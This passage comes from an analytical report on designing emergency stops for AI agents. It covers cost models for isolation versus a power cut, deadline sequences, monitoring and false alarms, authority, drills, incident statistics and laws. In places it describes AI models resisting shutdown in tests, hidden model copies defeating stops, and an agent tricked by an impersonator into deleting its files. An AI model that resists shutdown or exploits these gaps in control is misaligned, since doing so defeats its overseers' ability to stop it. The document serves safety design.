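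Those costs can be high. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors. Leaving 100,000 processors idle would cost $7.2 million a day at an assumed $3 an hour each, or about $100 million over two weeks. OpenAI could give its processors other work during the pause, so its actual loss was probably much smaller, though it reported "great cost and delays". Experts quoted by Forlini put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at only $4 million to $15 million.

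Competition adds to the pressure to restart, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had softened an earlier commitment to pause development, and asked whether financial ambitions would override the companies' safety concerns. OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It kept its largest run on hold for ten days after announcing the pause, at real expense, but it also decided for itself when each pause could end.

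The same pressure affects much smaller restarts. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, its programming tool, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. The user usually wants the task finished, and OpenAI expects some false alarms. After enough of them, many users will probably approve the next action without reviewing it. For tasks that customers run through their own programs, OpenAI's system stops the task instead, which leaves the decision to restart with whoever wrote the program. If that program automatically retries failed tasks, no person makes the decision.

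## Designing an emergency stop for advanced AI

Staff who find an AI system misbehaving may have only minutes to choose between isolating it and cutting its power. They can choose faster if they have estimated six quantities in advance:

- *h*, the harm the system does in each minute of isolation
- *t*, the number of minutes isolation takes
- *p*, the chance that isolation fails
- *q*, the chance that a power cut fails
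- *L*, the loss if a stop fails
- *C*, the extra cost of a power cut, such as damaged records and other services that go down with the system

On average, isolation costs *ht* + *pL* and a power cut costs *C* + *qL*. Staff should isolate first if

*ht* + (*p* − *q*)*L* < *C*.

Suppose an agent does $10,000 of harm a minute and takes five minutes to isolate. A failed stop would cost $50 million. A power cut would cost an extra $2 million but is certain to work. If *p* is the probability that isolation fails, the two methods have the same expected cost when 50,000 + 50,000,000*p* = 2,000,000, which gives *p* = 3.9 percent. If isolation fails less often than that, it is the better first step.

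This assumes that staff get only one attempt, but they can still cut the power if they notice that isolation has failed. Suppose outside checks catch 90 percent of failed isolations early enough for a power cut to prevent the large loss. A failed isolation then costs $2 million in 90 percent of cases and $50 million in the rest, or $6.8 million on average, and the break-even point rises to about 29 percent. Making isolation instantaneous would help far less, raising the original break-even point only from 3.9 to 4 percent.

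### Catastrophic losses and unknown odds

If a failed stop would cost $5 billion, a single attempt at isolation is the better choice only if it fails less than 0.039 percent of the time, or about once in 2,600 attempts. A company would need about 7,700 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident of that, and is unlikely to run that many.

As *L* grows, the harm during isolation and the cost of the power cut matter less, until the choice depends almost entirely on which method is less likely to fail. Sometimes the power cut is more likely to fail. If some of an agent's copies run in a data centre that staff can't reach, cutting the power might fail 40 percent of the time, while having the model provider refuse the agent's requests might fail 10 percent of the time. Staff should then call the provider first, however large the possible loss. Doing both at once would be better still.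 If the methods fail independently, both fail only 4 percent of the time, though a hidden copy of the model could defeat both.

When a failure could cause losses that nobody could repay or reverse, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable chance of failure, and use whatever combination of methods meets it, than to rely on average losses.

Staff will often not know *p* and might believe only that it is between 1 and 20 percent. Since the expected cost of isolation rises in a straight line with *p*, they can use their average estimate. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 10.5 percent, and in the original example they should cut the power. Cutting the power is also the less expensive mistake, wasting $1.45 million if *p* is really 1 percent, whereas isolating costs an extra $8.05 million on average if *p* is really 20 percent.

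A company can change *C*, the cost of a power cut, more easily than it can measure *p*, the probability that isolation will fail. If a fallback model and crash-tested software reduce *C* from $2 million to $500,000, the break-even value of *p* falls from 3.9 to 0.9 percent, so staff can justify cutting the power at a much lower risk that isolation will fail. If losing its AI service would cost a hospital without a fallback $60 million, a power cut would be worse than the $50 million loss it was meant to prevent, so the hospital could not justify using one in an emergency.

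### A sequence with deadlines

Because a power cut can follow a failed isolation, staff can combine the two in one procedure. The deadlines below are illustrative and run from the moment someone orders the stop:

| Deadline | Step | How staff check it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Disable restarts: block new copies, takeover by the standby site, and the queue | A harmless test copy fails to start |
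| 90 seconds | Deny model output and revoke the agent's keys | The inference engine refuses a test request, and the bank refuses the key |
| 2.5 minutes | Cut the network, except for the one-way connection that carries logs | Forbidden test connections fail |
| 5 minutes | Verify from outside | A device the agent can't reach sees no traffic, and outside services report no new activity |
| 30 minutes | Preserve state: copy the memory, logs and queue | Staff can open the copies on another machine |

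If any step misses its deadline, staff cut the power.

Staff should disable restarts first because an orchestrator that is still running can replace copies as fast as they stop them. They should block new copies without deleting the old ones, whose memory they want to preserve. A script can carry out the first three steps within seconds of each other. The deadline for stopping model output can't be shorter than the slowest control allows, which for OpenAI's Control Room is 35 seconds.

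A missed deadline is evidence that isolation is failing. Suppose isolation fails 3 percent of the time, and a step misses its deadline in 90 percent of the cases where isolation is failing and 5 percent of those where it is working. A missed deadline then raises the chance that isolation is failing from 3 percent to about 36 percent, which is above both break-even points in the example. Staff repairing a firewall rule will probably want another minute, so they should agree beforehand that the deadline is final.

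The deadlines also require someone to be at the breakers in time. If the nearest person with access is 20 minutes away, staff who miss the five-minute deadline must wait while the agent keeps running. That person should therefore leave as soon as isolation begins. The last deadline applies when the harm should already have stopped, and limits how long staff keep a distrusted machine running to collect evidence. After 30 minutes, they switch it off even if the copy is incomplete.

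### When to start with power

Staff should cut the power first if the harm during isolation would cost more than the power cut. At $500,000 of harm a minute, five minutes of isolation costs $2.5 million even if isolation always works, which is more than the $2 million power cut. Staff should also cut the power first if the agent has administrator access to the firewall, the orchestrator or the other controls that would isolate it, because *p* is then too high.

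Cutting power first is also a good choice when little depends on the machines. The training run in the earlier checkpoint example would lose about $8,000 of work. If its processors serve nobody else, even a minute's delay could do more damage than cutting the power. Whenever operators cut power first, someone should disable restarts at other sites at the same moment.

### Design constraints from systems safety

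A deadline is useful only if staff learn of the problem in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how control of an AI coding agent could fail inside its developer's company. One of its methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from aviation and other industries where accidents can happen even when no part has broken. Analysts list every command a person or machine can give, then work out when giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous. One dangerous case is a kill command that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output.

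From such cases, Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints on the whole system, several of which concern shutdown:

- Oversight must detect and interrupt any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If it can't, the developer must slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.
- If the agent has outrun its oversight and caused losses, the developer must halt it, check everything it did in that period and fix the delay before restarting it.
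- Nothing may come to depend on the agent in a way that prevents a rollback or an emergency shutdown. If something does, the developer must restore the ability to shut the agent down before it continues with safety-relevant work.
- If losses occur because nobody could shut the agent down, the developer must stop it by other means, such as terminating its infrastructure, isolating its network or revoking its credentials.

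OpenAI wrote after the July break-in that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", but a person who has to read an alert can't keep up with an agent that acts every five seconds. Delaying an agent's output is more practical. The invoice agent's proxy could hold each payment for an hour before sending it to the bank, which would give monitors and staff time to cancel it. Suppliers would hardly notice the delay, but it wouldn't suit an agent that balances an electricity grid.

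The analysis also lists ways a correct order to stop can fail. The stop may reach the wrong machine, miss programs the agent started, or kill a program halfway through and leave shared files locked. Within organisations, each controller may assume that another is dealing with the problem, or staff may know what to do but expect to be punished for doing it.

These findings are a checklist, with no estimate of how often each failure happens. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public documents. They used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, verified them, and then had another instance of the model group them into broader types.

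### Triggers and false alarms

Most alarms are ambiguous at first. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. If the alert is critical, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the job.

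This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But if both periods run their full length, the pause comes after an hour, by which time an agent that acts every five seconds has taken 720 steps. The phrase "expected to pause" also leaves the decision to people. In September, OpenAI still took hours to stop a training run after an alert.

Whether staff should pause a job before they investigate depends on how often alarms are real. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $20,000, a real incident does $10,000 of harm a minute, and an investigation takes 30 minutes. Waiting for the result costs $300,000 if the alarm is real and saves $20,000 if it is false. If *s* is the chance that the alarm is real, pausing at once is cheaper when

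300,000*s* > 20,000(1 − *s*),

or when *s* is above about 6 percent. A $2 million power cut needs much stronger evidence. Companies should therefore set a low threshold for a pause that they can easily reverse and a higher one for cutting the power.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, which is six or seven a day. At that rate staff may start to ignore alerts, and a mistaken shutdown can make people slower to order or obey the next one.

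An agent may fail gradually, drifting away from its task through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), in which a monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At five seconds a step, this gives about 19 seconds' warning, which could be too short for a stop that takes up to 35 seconds. The monitor would have to hold the agent's next action as soon as it raised the alarm.

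Developers can also tie a stop to a model's capabilities, before it does any harm. Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. When Astra seemed close to that threshold in August, the company at first paused only part of its work on the model, and Perez notes that development continued. Such a commitment is easier to enforce if it specifies which activities must stop and what happens while the evidence is uncertain.

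### Who may order a stop

Train passengers can raise an alarm, but drivers and controllers decide how to stop without endangering others on the line. Perez uses this as an example of a stop that needs coordination. An AI company could similarly let any employee order a brief pause, while a trained person on each shift decides whether to continue, isolate the system fully or cut the power.

Someone must have the authority to order an emergency stop, and that person must be easy to find. In the safety frameworks, risk reports and laws that Carlucci and colleagues examined, an executive could authorise temporary deployment of a model before a full audit, but no named person had the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may have assigned that authority without publishing it. If they haven't, staff could spend the first minutes of an emergency working out whom to call.

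People also hesitate when they have the authority to stop a system. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project in which they did so only about 3 percent of the time. Aviation responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore. A manager whose product would go offline has even more reason to wait. Companies should not punish people for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

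For the fastest harms, the monitor should pause the system before calling a person, whose main job would then be to decide whether to lift the pause. Perez argues that human oversight is a weak basis for an emergency stop because people's attention fades when a process rarely needs them to intervene. He cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies requiring human oversight, which found that the policies justify using algorithms by relying on checks that people can't perform.

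### Drills

A drill shows whether staff can meet the deadlines. They should carry out the real sequence on a test system, including an actual power cut, and have someone outside the team try to restart the system or send it requests. Some drills should begin at night or when the usual decision-maker is away. Organisers can also secretly make one isolation step fail to see whether anyone notices.

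Drills can also be used to estimate *p*, but slowly. About 76 successful drills in a row would give 95 percent confidence that isolation fails less than 3.9 percent of the time. At one drill a month, this would take more than six years, during which the system would change many times. Automated tests can check the technical steps more often, while full drills with people mainly test decisions and communication.

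A new model should prompt a new drill, because staff may have tuned the monitors to the previous one. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that permissions, alert thresholds and code review can all gradually loosen under the same pressure to work faster. They suggest recording the time between alerts and interventions and the number of exceptions to security rules. If response times keep rising, managers can act before a deadline is missed in an emergency. Because these figures could help attackers, developers would publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

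### The stop as a target

An attacker who controls an emergency stop can shut down a hospital's AI service, and one who disables the stop can keep a harmful agent running. Defences against one attack can make the other easier. A fail-closed inference engine stops when it loses contact with its control service, so an attacker can halt it by disrupting that service. If the engine is instead designed to keep running, the same disruption disables the emergency stop.

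Anyone who orders an AI system to stop must be able to prove they have the authority to do so. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The order should go to a conventional program that verifies the sender, and the model should play no part in the decision. Telling the model to accept shutdown is no substitute. In Palisade Research's tests, most models resisted shutdown more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

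Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against stolen accounts. Suppose 20 employees can order one, and each has an independent 1 percent chance a year of having their account stolen. An attacker then has about an 18 percent chance of obtaining at least one account in a year, but only about a 1.7 percent chance of obtaining at least two. However, a second approval delays the response to real emergencies and may be impossible to get at three in the morning. The delay is worth accepting for a power cut that would affect a hospital, but probably not for a ten-minute pause.

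Companies can also limit what each switch does. A stolen key that pauses only the invoice agent is much less useful to an attacker than one that stops every customer's service. On London's railways, people who stop an escalator without reasonable cause can be fined. Such fines may deter pranksters but do little against an attacker in another country, so companies need a fast, tested way to reverse a false stop.

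### What has stopped AI systems so far

Perez examined about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 after removing those in which AI was incidental. Two language models from rival laboratories coded each incident independently. In 972 incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

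| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| An infrastructure provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked in real time | 32 |

In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing one but didn't, which supports the case for clear authority and regular drills. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle. Perez judged that in 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use them or require their use. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology first.

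The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. Of the 35 that could not be stopped, 30 lacked the technology to do it. This suggests that a law giving officials the power to stop an agent would achieve little unless companies also built a way to stop it. However, 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only 6 were software agents, so there is very little evidence about systems like the invoice agent. Only two incidents in the whole set involved a system resisting a stop.

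The figures have other limits. The database contains reported failures, so it probably misses many harms that somebody stopped quietly. Perez didn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. He treated deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, although reliable screening isn't technically feasible. Classifying them differently would reduce the 506. He rechecked 24 cases on which both models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. The sample was too selective to give an overall error rate, but it shows that both models could make the same mistake.

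### What laws and bills require

Few laws address stopping an AI system that is already running. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and corporate frameworks and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of those seven concern a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The others mainly require suspending a service or its use. Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

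| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop the system | Who in government may order it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk systems must build in a stop for the people overseeing them | Nobody can order the use of the built-in stop | Adopted in 2024; high-risk duties postponed |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users must comply with a request unless they have good cause not to | The head of any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
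| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | The competent state agencies | In force since March 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of covered models and operators of computing clusters | Nobody | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | Developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a defined incident | Introduced in July 2026; not law by early October |

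Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure, and the Act also requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither provision specifies who inside the company may order the stop or when operation may resume. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission can separately require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

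SB 1047 was more specific about what had to stop, defining a "full shutdown" to cover the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill did not cover the tools and accounts a deployed agent uses, so the invoice agent's program could have kept sending payments already in its queue.

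The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced with one cosponsor, would require developers to be able to stop a model's output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The milder measures would let officials respond to a limited problem without disconnecting every customer. The bill does not set an order for the four measures. According to Perez, it was the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation, and the only one to require developers to preserve the model's weights and records when they stop it.

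Other American measures mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report when a model deceives them to evade their controls and greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but neither lets officials interrupt the model. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention stopping a system. Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's published frameworks focus on delaying development or release. In Perez's reading, none provides for halting a model that is already running. However, OpenAI has since built Control Room for its own research.

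None of the surveyed instruments in force covers the servers, the AI processors or the power supply, so none requires anyone to be able to make a hard power cut. They also don't set out how to coordinate a stop across several companies. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each point where someone can interrupt an agent, an emergency public power over the infrastructure, and a right for supervisors and independent evaluators to see the evidence they need to decide. Governments would have to define the emergency power narrowly, because an official who can switch off a data centre could do so by mistake or for political reasons.

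Even a good law depends on whether the company running the model cooperates. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they run. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but Ansari rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove restrictions built into it, but controls on the platform that runs it can remain in place. A law that covered servers as well as models could therefore restrict a company that had removed its model's safeguards, provided the company still rented its machines from a provider subject to the law.
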